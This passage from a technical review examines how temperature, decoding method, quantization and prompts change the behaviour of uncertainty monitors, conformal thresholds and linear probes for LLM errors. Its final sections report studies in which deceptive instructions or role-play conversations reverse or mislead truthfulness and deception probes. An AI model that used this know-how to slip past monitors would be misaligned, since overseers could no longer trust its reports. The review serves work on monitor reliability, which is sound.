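A partial response can be worse than none, because the monitor still produces a score. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested a score called TopK, the sum of the mean token entropy over the likeliest candidates at each position and the variance of the average log-probability across ten sampled answers. They requested five candidates per token, but GPT-5.4 returned only one. A single candidate has zero entropy, so TopK lost its first term. Because that term is never negative, a threshold set with five candidates would flag fewer answers after a switch to GPT-5.4, even if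 the model's uncertainty had not changed. Losing the term can also weaken the score's ranking of answers. On saved answers to finance and law questions, TopK had an AUROC of 0.735 with five candidates and 0.621 with one.

### Temperature sweeps

When the server returns raw values, any change in AUROC between temperatures comes from the new answers and their errors.

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, ran a temperature sweep with a monitor that makes one pass over each answer. They compute the entropy at every token from the 20 most likely candidates, reduce the sequence to a few summary statistics, and train a small classifier to predict whether the answer is right. For the sweep, they left out the classifier and measured how well each statistic alone separated wrong answers from right ones. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered the same 500 problems from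 the MATH benchmark at four temperatures, with three random seeds at each. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the seeds.

| Statistic | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of token entropies | 0.787–0.816 | 0.805–0.826 | 0.803–0.839 | 0.812–0.815 |
| 10th percentile of token entropy | 0.812–0.834 | 0.806–0.830 | 0.829–0.837 | 0.801–0.831 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.657–0.702 | 0.657–0.728 | 0.717–0.746 | 0.724–0.748 |
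| Mean negative log-probability | 0.629–0.660 | 0.625–0.698 | 0.688–0.716 | 0.713–0.737 |

For the sum and the 10th percentile, temperature mattered about as little as the choice of seed. The two averages improved as the temperature rose, and their ranges at 0.3 and 1.0 do not overlap. Many operators divide log-probabilities by length, so they are using one of the more temperature-sensitive scores in the set.

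The experiment does not establish why. One possibility is that at temperature 1 the model occasionally draws an unlikely token, which raises the average negative log-probability and can also lead to a wrong solution. The higher temperature would then add errors that an average of log-probabilities can detect. The sum may be stable partly because it grows with length, and hard problems tend to need long solutions at any temperature.

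Memoli Buffa and Del Corro conclude that their choice of features is robust to temperature. That is fair for ranking on this model and benchmark. But their monitor averages the classifier's predictions over a batch of traffic to estimate the model's accuracy on that batch, and this estimate depends on calibration. Across pairs of model and benchmark in their results, the AUROC for single answers, which measures ranking, explained less than 10% of the variation in the error of the batch estimates. They add that averaging over hundreds or thousands of answers evens out the variability between answers. This works for random noise, but if a higher temperature raises the entropy of nearly every answer, the average shifts too. Testing this would require running the classifier fitted at temperature 0.5 unchanged at the other three temperatures.

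Monitors that compare repeated samples are more likely to depend on temperature, because they rely on differences between the samples. Pawar and colleagues found that the samples often agree even when the model is wrong. At the default temperature of 1, they drew ten answers per question for most of their benchmarks, turned each answer into a vector with an embedding model, and grouped answers with similar vectors. Among questions that the model got wrong, the share for which all the answers fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in all of these cases. The grouping method may explain part of this result, because two dates a year apart can have very similar vectors. Farquhar and colleagues' entailment test might have separated them.

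Raising the temperature looks like the obvious remedy. Pawar and colleagues varied it from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that higher temperatures generally left fewer questions with a single group, but did not consistently raise AUROC. They give the clearest numbers for Stacked, a family of classifiers that combine token probabilities with semantic features:

| Benchmark | AUROC at T = 0.5 | AUROC at T = 1.2 |
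|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

The HotpotQA results fit the simple explanation that the classifiers do better when sampled answers disagree more. As the temperature rose, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group dropped from 0.89 to 0.79. On AmbigQA, however, the classifiers did best at the temperature where that share was highest. One AmbigQA question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Sampling at a higher temperature produces more of these valid answers, and the added disagreement does not indicate an error.

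This agrees with the theoretical prediction that temperature can raise or lower AUROC, with the largest effect on open-ended questions, but the evidence is weak because each benchmark had only about 200 questions. With that many questions, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 when half the answers are wrong, and a larger one when the split is less even. The gain on HotpotQA could be due to chance. The drop on AmbigQA is too large to be due to chance alone, but the trained classifier's AUROC was below 0.5, which suggests that it had partly fitted noise in its small training set.

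A monitor built this way also has two thresholds that can become unsuitable when decoding settings change. One sets which answers are flagged, and the other sets how similar two answers must be to share a group. Pawar and colleagues chose the similarity threshold separately for each dataset, from 0.80 for short reading-comprehension answers to 0.95 for the ambiguous questions. If a higher temperature makes the wording more varied, the similarity between two answers with the same meaning may fall below the old threshold, raising the entropy even though the meanings are no more varied. They recommend choosing the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold together for each use.

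### Greedy search, beam search and contrastive methods

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared deterministic decoding methods. They also ran a small test on Llama2-7B-Chat, where sampling had almost no effect. With the answer's negative log-likelihood as the score, their metric, averaged over five measures, was 31.2 for greedy decoding, 30.8 for temperature sampling and 31.0 for top-p sampling.

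Their metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which suits tasks such as translation where answers are better or worse and not simply right or wrong. Rank the answers by uncertainty, reject the most uncertain first, and track the average quality of those that remain. A good score makes the average climb quickly. An oracle that knew each answer's true quality would make it climb as fast as possible, and random rejection would leave it flat on average. The ratio is

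PRR = A_score / A_oracle

where each A is the area between the quality curve and the flat line for random rejection. (The paper's formula doesn't mention the flat line, but without it the ratio could not be negative, and many of the published values are.)

Suppose that three of four answers are right, so that random rejection leaves an average quality of 0.75. The oracle rejects the wrong answer first, which raises the average to 1 and gains 0.25 at each of three steps, or 0.75 in total. A monitor that rejects one right answer and then the wrong one has averages of 0.67, 1 and 1, for a total gain of −0.08 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.42. Its PRR is 0.42 / 0.75 = 0.56, or 56 on the paper's scale of 100. A monitor that keeps the wrong answer until last has a PRR of −144. Random rejection has a PRR of zero, and a negative value means that the monitor tends to reject the better answers first.

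Hashimoto and colleagues tested three chat models on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and short programming problems. They used two uncertainty scores, the negative log-likelihood of the whole answer and the mean token entropy. Four of their decoding methods show the main pattern:

- Greedy search takes the likeliest token at every step.
- Beam search keeps several partial answers alive and extends the ones with the highest joint probability.
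- Contrastive search picks among the likeliest tokens but subtracts a penalty for similarity to earlier tokens, which discourages repetition.
- Contrastive decoding runs a second, much smaller "amateur" model alongside the main one, and prefers tokens that the main model favours more strongly than the amateur does.

The table gives the mean PRR over seven combinations of task and quality measure, first for negative log-likelihood and then for mean token entropy.

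| Decoding method | Llama2-7B-Chat | Llama3-8B-RLHF | Zephyr-7B-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 24.6 / 18.9 | 23.6 / 22.4 | 30.5 / 26.8 |
| Beam search | 23.5 / 15.1 | 14.0 / 4.1 | 26.5 / 22.5 |
| Contrastive search | 24.5 / 19.4 | 24.0 / 23.4 | 31.4 / 28.1 |
| Contrastive decoding | 24.1 / 30.5 | −19.1 / 15.3 | no result |

The paper's main finding is that contrastive search gives the best uncertainty estimates on average. Its lead over greedy search is never more than 1.3 points, and there is no lead for negative log-likelihood on Llama2-7B-Chat. (The averages printed for that model do not match the seven values beside them, so the table uses recalculated ones.) Contrastive search also had an advantage in the comparison, because Hashimoto and colleagues chose the best of three penalty strengths for each task and quality measure, whereas greedy search has nothing to tune. They attribute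 the gain to reduced repetition, since repetitive text tends to make models overconfident. Contrastive search produced the most varied wording overall, but on Zephyr's trivia answers the variety was practically the same as under greedy search. An operator who switches between greedy and contrastive search can expect the ranking to hold up but has little reason to expect an improvement.

The effect of contrastive decoding is much less predictable. On translations by Llama2-7B-Chat, with quality measured by the automatic metric COMET, it raised the PRR of negative log-likelihood from 46.5 to 54.2. On translations by Llama3-8B-RLHF, it lowered that PRR from 82.3, which is excellent, to −57.1, which is worse than random. The PRR of mean token entropy stayed positive on the same Llama3 translations, at 25.7, so the same change of decoder can reverse one score and leave another usable. Contrastive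 decoding also affected answer quality. Llama2-7B-Chat solved 35% of the programming problems with greedy search and 16% with contrastive decoding.

Programming tasks produced negative ratios even with greedy search. The PRR of negative log-likelihood was −11.0 for Llama2-7B-Chat, −30.8 for Llama3-8B-RLHF and −27.4 for Zephyr. There were only 164 problems, and the first value is little more than one standard deviation below zero, but the other two are about four and five standard deviations below. A monitor that withheld the least likely programs from those two models would have withheld the better ones. The sign varied with the model and the decoder. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a slightly positive ratio of 2.3, while Llama2-13B-Chat had −17.9 with greedy search and 15.9 with contrastive search.

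The apparently strong PRR of 63 on trivia may partly reflect answer length rather than error. Hashimoto and colleagues measured answer quality with ROUGE-L, which counts word overlap with a reference answer. Llama2-7B-Chat averaged only 11 out of 100, more likely because its answers were wordy than because it knew almost no trivia. Extra words lower an answer's ROUGE-L score and also raise its negative log-likelihood.

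The best decoder also depended on how developers had trained the model. Hashimoto and colleagues compared a Llama3-8B model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, with versions trained further on human preferences. Beam search did better in more cases on the supervised model than on the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that preference training makes token probabilities overconfident, so beam search can give a poor answer a low uncertainty score. Overall, PRR fell on trivia after RLHF and tended to rise on translation. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, improved PRR in fewer cases. Greedy and contrastive search improved on translation after RLHF but not after DPO.

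Length may again partly explain the fall on trivia. With greedy search, the supervised model averaged 53 on ROUGE-L and the RLHF version averaged 6, a drop that looks more like a change in answering style than a loss of knowledge. An operator who chose a decoding method because it suited the monitor before preference training may need a different one afterwards.

### Numerical precision

Unlike temperature, quantization changes the raw logits themselves, so a server that returns raw log-probabilities gives no protection against it.

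The same rounding error changes the probability of a doubtful answer far more than that of a confident one. Suppose an answer competes with a single alternative, and rounding errors lower its logit by 0.5 relative to the alternative's. A probability of 0.50 then falls to 0.38, 0.95 falls to 0.92, and 0.99 falls to 0.984. Rounding errors can also change which of two nearly tied tokens greedy search picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

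In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence before and after using GPTQ to compress them to 4 bits. Confidence in the correct answers fell by an amount that varied with the type and size of the model. The samples most affected were those on which the full-precision model had low confidence.

This matters for a reliability monitor because its threshold usually lies among the doubtful answers, where scores move most. The monitor's performance could get better or worse. If the model becomes less confident in correct answers and they stay correct, false alarms rise. If it now gets some of them wrong, the higher uncertainty is appropriate, and recall may even improve.

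Quantization errors can accumulate over a long answer, which single-token tests can't show. If a token has a probability of 0.9 and quantization narrows its logit gap by 0.1, its log-probability falls by about 0.01. Over 100 such tokens, the summed log-probability falls by about 1, which could easily move an answer across a threshold, while the average per token falls by only 0.01. Errors that vary randomly in sign would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 0.1 in the sum. A small but consistent bias can therefore shift a summed score more than larger random errors do. Averaging limits this shift, but dividing by length made the score more sensitive to temperature in the Entropy Sentinel sweep, so neither the sum nor the average is the safe choice for both changes.

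Tao and colleagues evaluate each quantized variant separately. Broad comparisons like theirs suit someone who is choosing a quantized model and will fit a new monitor to it. The pharmacists' team can't use them to determine whether the threshold from spring still works on the 4-bit copy.

### What the old threshold would do

The decoding experiments contain some indirect evidence on this. Besides rankings, Hashimoto and colleagues published the average score under each decoder. One of the decoders was DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of the model's last layer with those of an earlier layer in order to favour factual tokens. On trivia questions it changed the level of the entropy score far more than its ranking:

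| Model | Mean token entropy, greedy search | Mean token entropy, DoLa | PRR, greedy search | PRR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.13 | 0.05 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Llama3-8B-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.41 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 0.44 | 0.26 | 53.8 | 52.0 |

If DoLa halved every score, a threshold of 1.0 would flag only the answers that used to score above 2.0. The averages show that the old threshold now applies to a very different set of scores, but we can't calculate the new false-positive rate or recall without knowing how the scores of right and wrong answers each changed.

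Other averages in the same study are less trustworthy. Beam search nearly tripled the average negative log-likelihood of Llama2-7B-Chat's trivia answers, from 8.4 to 25.0. Because beam search looks for more probable answers, it should lower this figure unless the answers get longer. For SLED, another decoder meant to improve factual accuracy, the average was −1,721, but a true negative log-likelihood can't be negative because no probability exceeds 1. At least some of these scores must come from modified values that the decoding software returned in place of the model's own probabilities. This is the raw-versus-processed problem again, and it may explain part of beam search's poor results. An operator who changes decoders can avoid it by running the finished text through the model again and computing the log-probabilities from the raw logits.

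Most of the experiments on temperature, decoding and precision evaluate the score separately in each configuration, so they test its ranking or calibration, not whether an old threshold still works. For example, Pawar and colleagues report recall at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%, which implies a new threshold for each run. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead carry a threshold from one configuration to another and measure how its error rate changes.

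The pharmacists' team could run a similar test in two stages when it moves to the 4-bit copy. First, it would have the new copy score the old, already graded answers and count the flags at the old threshold. Any difference comes from the scoring, since the text and its correctness are the same. Then it would have the new copy answer the questions, grade those answers and count the flags again, which adds the effect of the new text and the new errors. If the team instead changes the temperature on a server that returns raw log-probabilities, the first stage should show no difference. If there is one, the team should check the server's settings before attributing the difference to the model.

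## Tests of thresholds set under one configuration and used under another

Conformal prediction sets a threshold to meet a stated target, such as including the right answer 90% of the time. This makes the threshold easy to test under a new configuration, because anyone can apply it there and check whether it still meets the target.

### How a conformal threshold works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, suits questions with a fixed list of possible answers. It scores every option, including those the model didn't pick, and returns a set of plausible ones:

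1. Choose a score that is high when an option fits the model's output badly. The main experiments of Doula and Mühlhäuser use the LAC score, which is 1 minus the option's probability.
2. Take n calibration questions with known answers and compute the score of the right option for each.
3. Sort these scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 999 questions and α = 0.1, k is 900.
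4. For a new question, return every option that scores q or less.

Coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the right option. If the new question resembles the old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores. That score is therefore among the lowest k with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, also give an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which holds when no scores are tied. With 999 questions and α = 0.1, coverage is between 90% and 90.1%.

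This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate, since a poor model gets larger sets. It does require the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Scores are exchangeable when the questions are drawn at random from one pool and run under one configuration, and thresholds can then carry over very well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a random half of the data to set thresholds for abandoning a model's reasoning partway. On the other half, the share of abandoned answers missed its target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

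A new configuration can break exchangeability, because the calibration scores then come from one distribution and the new scores from another. The set contains the right option exactly when that option's score is at most q, so

coverage after the change = P(V_new ≤ q_old) = F_new(q_old)

Here V_new is the correct option's score under the new configuration and F_new is its cumulative distribution function. Coverage rises if the change lowers these scores and falls if it raises them. Doula and Mühlhäuser give an extreme case, in which every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so coverage drops to zero.

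### Why lowering the temperature can raise or lower coverage

Suppose a question has two options, and the right one has a logit 1 below the other's. Its probability is 1/(1 + e^(1/T)), so its LAC score, which is one minus that probability, is 0.62 at temperature 2 and 0.88 at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 0.70 therefore includes the right option in the prediction set at temperature 2 but excludes it at 0.5. The set shrinks from both options to the wrong one alone, which makes the model look more certain.

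With two options, a threshold of 0.70 admits an option that trails by up to 0.85 × T logits, where T is the temperature. This margin is 1.69 logits at temperature 2 and 0.42 at temperature 0.5. A threshold of 0.30 admits an option only if it leads by at least 0.85 × T logits, so lowering the temperature makes the test easier to pass. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces coverage if the threshold is above 0.5 and increases it if the threshold is below 0.5.

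Whether the threshold is below or above 0.5 depends on the model's accuracy. If the model picks the correct option 95% of the time, a threshold below 0.5 can reach 90% coverage, although some sets will be empty. If the model is correct only 60% of the time, the threshold has to be above 0.5 to admit many correct options that the model didn't rank first.

### Twelve combinations of precision and temperature

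Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They combined three precisions (16-bit, INT8 and 4-bit NF4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). They set a threshold under each of the twelve configurations, aiming for 0.90 coverage, and then used it under the other eleven. The table shows average coverage across the models when they ran at 4 bits and temperature 0.5.

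| Benchmark | Threshold from the same configuration | Average over the other 11 thresholds | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions with up to ten options) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions (choosing a phone function) | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

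The sets on MMLU-Pro also shrank, from an average of 7.1 options under the matched thresholds to 4.0 under the mismatched ones. A monitor that flagged questions with large sets would flag fewer questions, even though the sets omitted the right option far more often.

The two-option arithmetic explains much of these results. It implies that a lower coverage target, which allows a stricter threshold, should turn coverage losses at low temperature into gains. This happened on CommonsenseQA. With a 95% target, mismatched thresholds gave too little coverage on average for all eight models. With a 70% target, they gave too much for seven of them. The exception was a distilled DeepSeek model, which needed the largest sets to reach 70% and so was probably the least accurate.

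The arithmetic also implies that an accurate model will lose coverage when the temperature rises, and Qwen2.5-7B on DBPedia-14 is an extreme example. At 4 bits and temperature 0.5, its matched sets held an average of 0.92 topics, so some were empty, and even the worst mismatched threshold gave a coverage of 0.881. Averaged over all four deployment temperatures, its worst-case coverage was only 0.220, which is 0.881 divided by 4. Worst-case coverage at the other three temperatures must therefore have been almost zero, and the average set sizes confirm that nearly every set there was empty. This is an exception to the paper's conclusion that low-temperature deployment is consistently the most sensitive to a mismatch.

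These temperature effects come entirely from scoring. Doula and Mühlhäuser divided the logits by the temperature before computing each option's probability, and they sampled no outputs. If a server returns raw log-probabilities, as vLLM does by default, the same monitor would compute identical scores at every temperature, so its coverage would not change. The large loss on MMLU-Pro is a risk for monitors that use probabilities computed after temperature scaling. Some of the tested changes were larger than most operators would make, such as setting a threshold at temperature 2 and using it at 0.5.

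The loss of coverage also depends on the type of score. RAPS, another conformal score, adds up the probabilities of an option and all the likelier ones, then adds a small penalty for each place the option ranks below the top. On MMLU-Pro, its average coverage was 0.955 with matched thresholds and 0.876 with mismatched ones, a much smaller loss than with LAC. One likely reason for the smaller loss is that temperature largely preserves the order of the options, so the rank penalty changes little when the probabilities change. The mismatched RAPS sets contained 7.2 options on average, about as many as the matched LAC sets.

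### Numerical precision by itself

Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that changing either temperature or quantization alone is enough to cause a mismatch. To isolate quantization, they fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three deployment precisions. But each deployment still used thresholds from all eleven other configurations, nine of which had a different temperature. Average coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648, close to the 0.639 for 4-bit deployment alone. This shows that the loss is not specific to 4-bit models, but not that a change in precision caused it.

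The paper's heatmaps cover every pair of configurations, including pairs that differ only in precision, but its summary figures do not report those pairs separately. Readers can work out the effect for some of these pairs from the results of another method in the study, which always uses the largest of the twelve thresholds. For several models, that threshold was set at one precision and temperature 0.5, so applying it to another precision at the same temperature changes only the precision.

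The effect was modest in these cases, and its direction depended on the model. On DBPedia-14 and MMLU-Pro, applying a threshold set at 8-bit or 16-bit precision to the 4-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B raised coverage by 2 to 4 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B, applying a 4-bit threshold to the 8-bit and 16-bit versions raised coverage by 3 to 4 points.

Because this method always uses the largest threshold, it can only show gains in coverage. Applying a smaller threshold to the configuration that had the largest one would lower coverage, possibly by more. For Qwen2.5-3B on DBPedia-14, the 4-bit version had the largest threshold. Using the 16-bit version's threshold on it would give coverage between 0.757 and 0.900. Quantization alone can therefore shift coverage, but the shifts that can be calculated are far smaller than the 26-point average loss on MMLU-Pro. When the pharmacists'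 team moved to a 4-bit copy, its old threshold could have become too strict or too lenient.

### An error limit under a new prompt

Users of the pharmacists' assistant care what share of the answers they receive are wrong, so a reliability monitor needs to control this share, called the selective risk, rather than coverage. A threshold can meet its coverage target and still allow a high selective risk. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) used conformal sets to decide which inputs two models should answer, with a nominal limit of 10%. The selective risk was 24.5% for one model and 12.1% for the other.

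Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds directly on selective risk, the error rate among the answers the monitor lets through. Their uncertainty score is the negative log-probability of the model's chosen option, and the monitor withholds answers that score above the threshold. For each candidate threshold, they counted the errors among the calibration answers it would let through and computed a 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate. They chose the most permissive threshold for which this limit was at most 10%. Even with no errors, the monitor must let through at least 29 calibration answers before the limit falls below 10%.

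One study set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a default prompt, using school science questions from the ARC Challenge benchmark. It then changed the prompt template and compared the original threshold with a new one set for each template.

| Prompt template | Selective risk, old threshold | Share answered, old threshold | Selective risk, new threshold | Share answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
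| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Formal academic wording | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Explicit reasoning steps | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

The formal wording made almost no difference. The reasoning prompt raised the selective risk to about twice the 10% limit. A new threshold brought it back below the limit, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions.

Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to higher entropy: the reasoning prompt spreads probability over more possibilities, which makes the old threshold too permissive. This explanation is incomplete, because higher uncertainty scores would make a fixed threshold withhold more answers. The share answered did fall, but the wrong answers that got through rose from 6.3% of all questions to 13.7%. The model must have made more mistakes with the reasoning prompt, become more confident in its mistakes,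 or both. This would also explain why the new threshold had to be so strict to restore the error limit, since changing the threshold could not make the model more accurate or the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment tests a reliability monitor directly, because the label is whether the model's own answer was wrong. It covers only one model, one benchmark and two alternative templates, so it shows that a prompt change can make a threshold fail, but not how often. Some violations also occur without a configuration change. In separate tests on the same benchmark with the default prompt, Qwen3-4B's selective risk exceeded 10% in 11% of random splits.

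Salem and colleagues say that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to recalibrate after a prompt change. When they changed the benchmark for Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to ARC Challenge, 25 new labelled examples were too few to justify any threshold. With 50 examples, the model could answer 28% of the questions. This rose to 68% with 250 examples and 70% with 500.

They also tested quantization, but chose a new threshold at each precision, so the results don't show how well a threshold set at one precision works at another. Average selective risk stayed below 10% for all three models, but Gemma-3-4B answered 29% of the questions at 16 bits and only 6% at 4 bits. The team recommends setting a new threshold whenever the precision changes.

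### Thresholds for an unknown configuration

Setting a new threshold requires knowing that the configuration has changed. A customer of a hosted model may not know its precision or notice when the provider changes it. A threshold set on pooled calibration data from many configurations meets its target only on average over the same mix, so it can still miss the target under any one of them. On MMLU-Pro, a threshold pooled over all twelve configurations gave a coverage of 0.686 when the models ran at 4 bits and temperature 0.5.

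Doula and Mühlhäuser test two more cautious methods. The simpler one, MaxThr, sets a threshold for each configuration and always uses the largest. Raising a threshold can add options to a set but never remove any, so coverage meets the target under every configuration the operator listed, though this isn't guaranteed for configurations left out.

The other method, Latent-robust, tries to infer the configuration from the model's output. It sets a threshold for each configuration at 95% coverage instead of 90%. For a new question, it counts how many options each of the twelve thresholds would admit. A classifier uses these counts to estimate which configuration produced the output, and a further conformal step turns its estimates into a list that includes the true configuration at least 95% of the time. The method applies the largest threshold among the listed configurations. There is at most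 a 5% chance that the list omits the true configuration and at most a 5% chance that the right option exceeds that configuration's threshold, so coverage is at least 90%.

Both methods achieve coverage by enlarging the sets. The table gives average results for the eight 4-bit models on MMLU-Pro, where questions have about 9.5 options on average. The figures for the higher temperatures are calculated from the paper's averages.

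| Method | Coverage at T = 0.5 | Options per set at T = 0.5 | Coverage at T = 1 to 2 | Options per set at T = 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched threshold | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| MaxThr | 0.92 | 7.5 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Latent-robust | 0.97 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 9.5 |

MaxThr adds few options at temperature 0.5 because the largest threshold comes from that temperature. At higher temperatures it returns nearly every option, which guarantees coverage but gives the user almost no information. On MMLU-Pro, Latent-robust ruled out some of the twelve configurations but left an average of 6.6 as plausible, and its stricter thresholds added more options than ruling out configurations removed.

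When an operator doesn't know which configuration is running, no single threshold for flagging doubtful answers guards against both false alarms and missed errors. In the earlier example, an update adds 0.5 to every score, so the threshold that flags 5% of right answers rises from 1.645 to 2.145. Using 2.145 keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% under either version, but catches only 44% of wrong answers if the old version is running. Using 1.645 catches at least 64% of wrong answers under either version, but flags 12.6% of right answers if the new version is running. An operator who records the configuration with each answer can avoid this choice by keeping a separate threshold for each configuration.

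## Experiments that change the system prompt or the conversation

Earlier exchanges in a conversation can alter every later activation, just as a new system prompt can. The pharmacists' team writes the system prompt, but its users write much of the conversation, so a monitor can run on a context that nobody tested even when the configuration stays the same.

Much of the evidence on probes comes from lie detection. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. If a model names the wrong protein because it learned the wrong one, a perfect lie detector would not flag the answer, but a reliability monitor must. Experiments on lies can therefore show how a prompt misleads a probe, but not how often a probe for errors would fail.

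### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They gave the model each question twice, once with "yes" filled in as the answer and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the answer's token. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and its weights define the "factuality" direction.

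To follow this direction through a conversation, they computed a margin score over a set of questions:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the regression's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when the order is reversed. Any shift common to both answers cancels out, so the margin, like AUROC, does not measure how well a fixed threshold performs.

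In the simplest test, the user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples. Gemma complied, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%. The margin shrank after the first exchange and became negative after the examples. A direction fitted to ethical questions reversed in the same way.

One explanation is that the regression learned what the model is supposed to say in context rather than what is factual. Gemma answers nearly all these questions correctly in an empty context, so the two labels were almost identical in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, kept the factual labels, and obtained a direction that stayed consistent on opposite day.

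It did not stay consistent in longer conversations. They replayed two existing scripts as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious, and in the other a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. General facts kept roughly their old margins, but the margins for questions on the topic of each conversation turned negative. Gemma's own answers changed too:

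| Questions | Accuracy in an empty context | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (both conversations) |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

After the chakra conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong, and the probe tended to score the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. This is close to the worst case for a monitor, and an operator who checked the monitor on general knowledge would have found little wrong. Directions fitted without the opposite-day data behaved similarly in both conversations, so the extra training data had protected the probe against little besides the opposite-day prompt.

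Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer partly by how well it classified general facts after these same conversations, which could have made general facts look more stable than they are. That choice doesn't explain the reversal, which appeared across nearly all the layers where factuality was decodable.

Several variations suggest that role-play is the cause. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model, clearly presented as fiction, had a much weaker effect. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its own statements about chakras moved the margin most of the way back to zero, but did not make it positive. That exchange also lowered the margin on general facts while accuracy on them stayed at 95%, so context can change a probe's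 scores without a matching change in accuracy.

The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so a test on a small model could give false reassurance. However, there were only two conversations, both extreme, and nobody has shown that an ordinary exchange about drug doses would cause the same reversal.

### What a deceptive instruction leaves in place

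In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to label statements "True" or "False" under a truthful, a neutral or a deceptive prompt. The deceptive prompt cut Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%. Under all three prompts, a linear probe on the activations just before the answer could predict which word the model would produce. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the factual signal and that its later layers merely switch the output.

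The probes can't show whether the truth direction stayed the same or reversed under a deceptive prompt. Each prompt had its own probe, trained to predict the model's output rather than the truth of the statement. When a model almost always answers the opposite of the truth, a probe that predicts its answer also predicts the truth with its sign flipped. Such a probe would succeed whether or not the direction had reversed. The experiment does show that information about the truth is available under a deceptive prompt, but a frozen probe works only if its original weights still decode that information correctly.

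Other measurements in the same study suggest that changing the prompt changes the model's activations considerably. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a large number of features, few of them active at once. On simple statements about cities, Llama's features under the deceptive prompt diverged sharply from those under the truthful prompt around layers 10 to 15, while the truthful and neutral prompts produced much more similar features.

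### Probes that learn their training prompt

Researchers commonly train deception probes on pairs of examples that differ only in the system prompt. For example, the statement "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" appears once with a system prompt about an honest person and once with a prompt about a deceptive person. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases from activations on all but the last five tokens of the statement. Because the statement is identical in both cases, the probe can rely only on the prompt's effect on those activations.

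Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying four choices, and repeated the sweep on Llama 3.3 70B. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in the probes' AUROC among the choices:

| Choice made in training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
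| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
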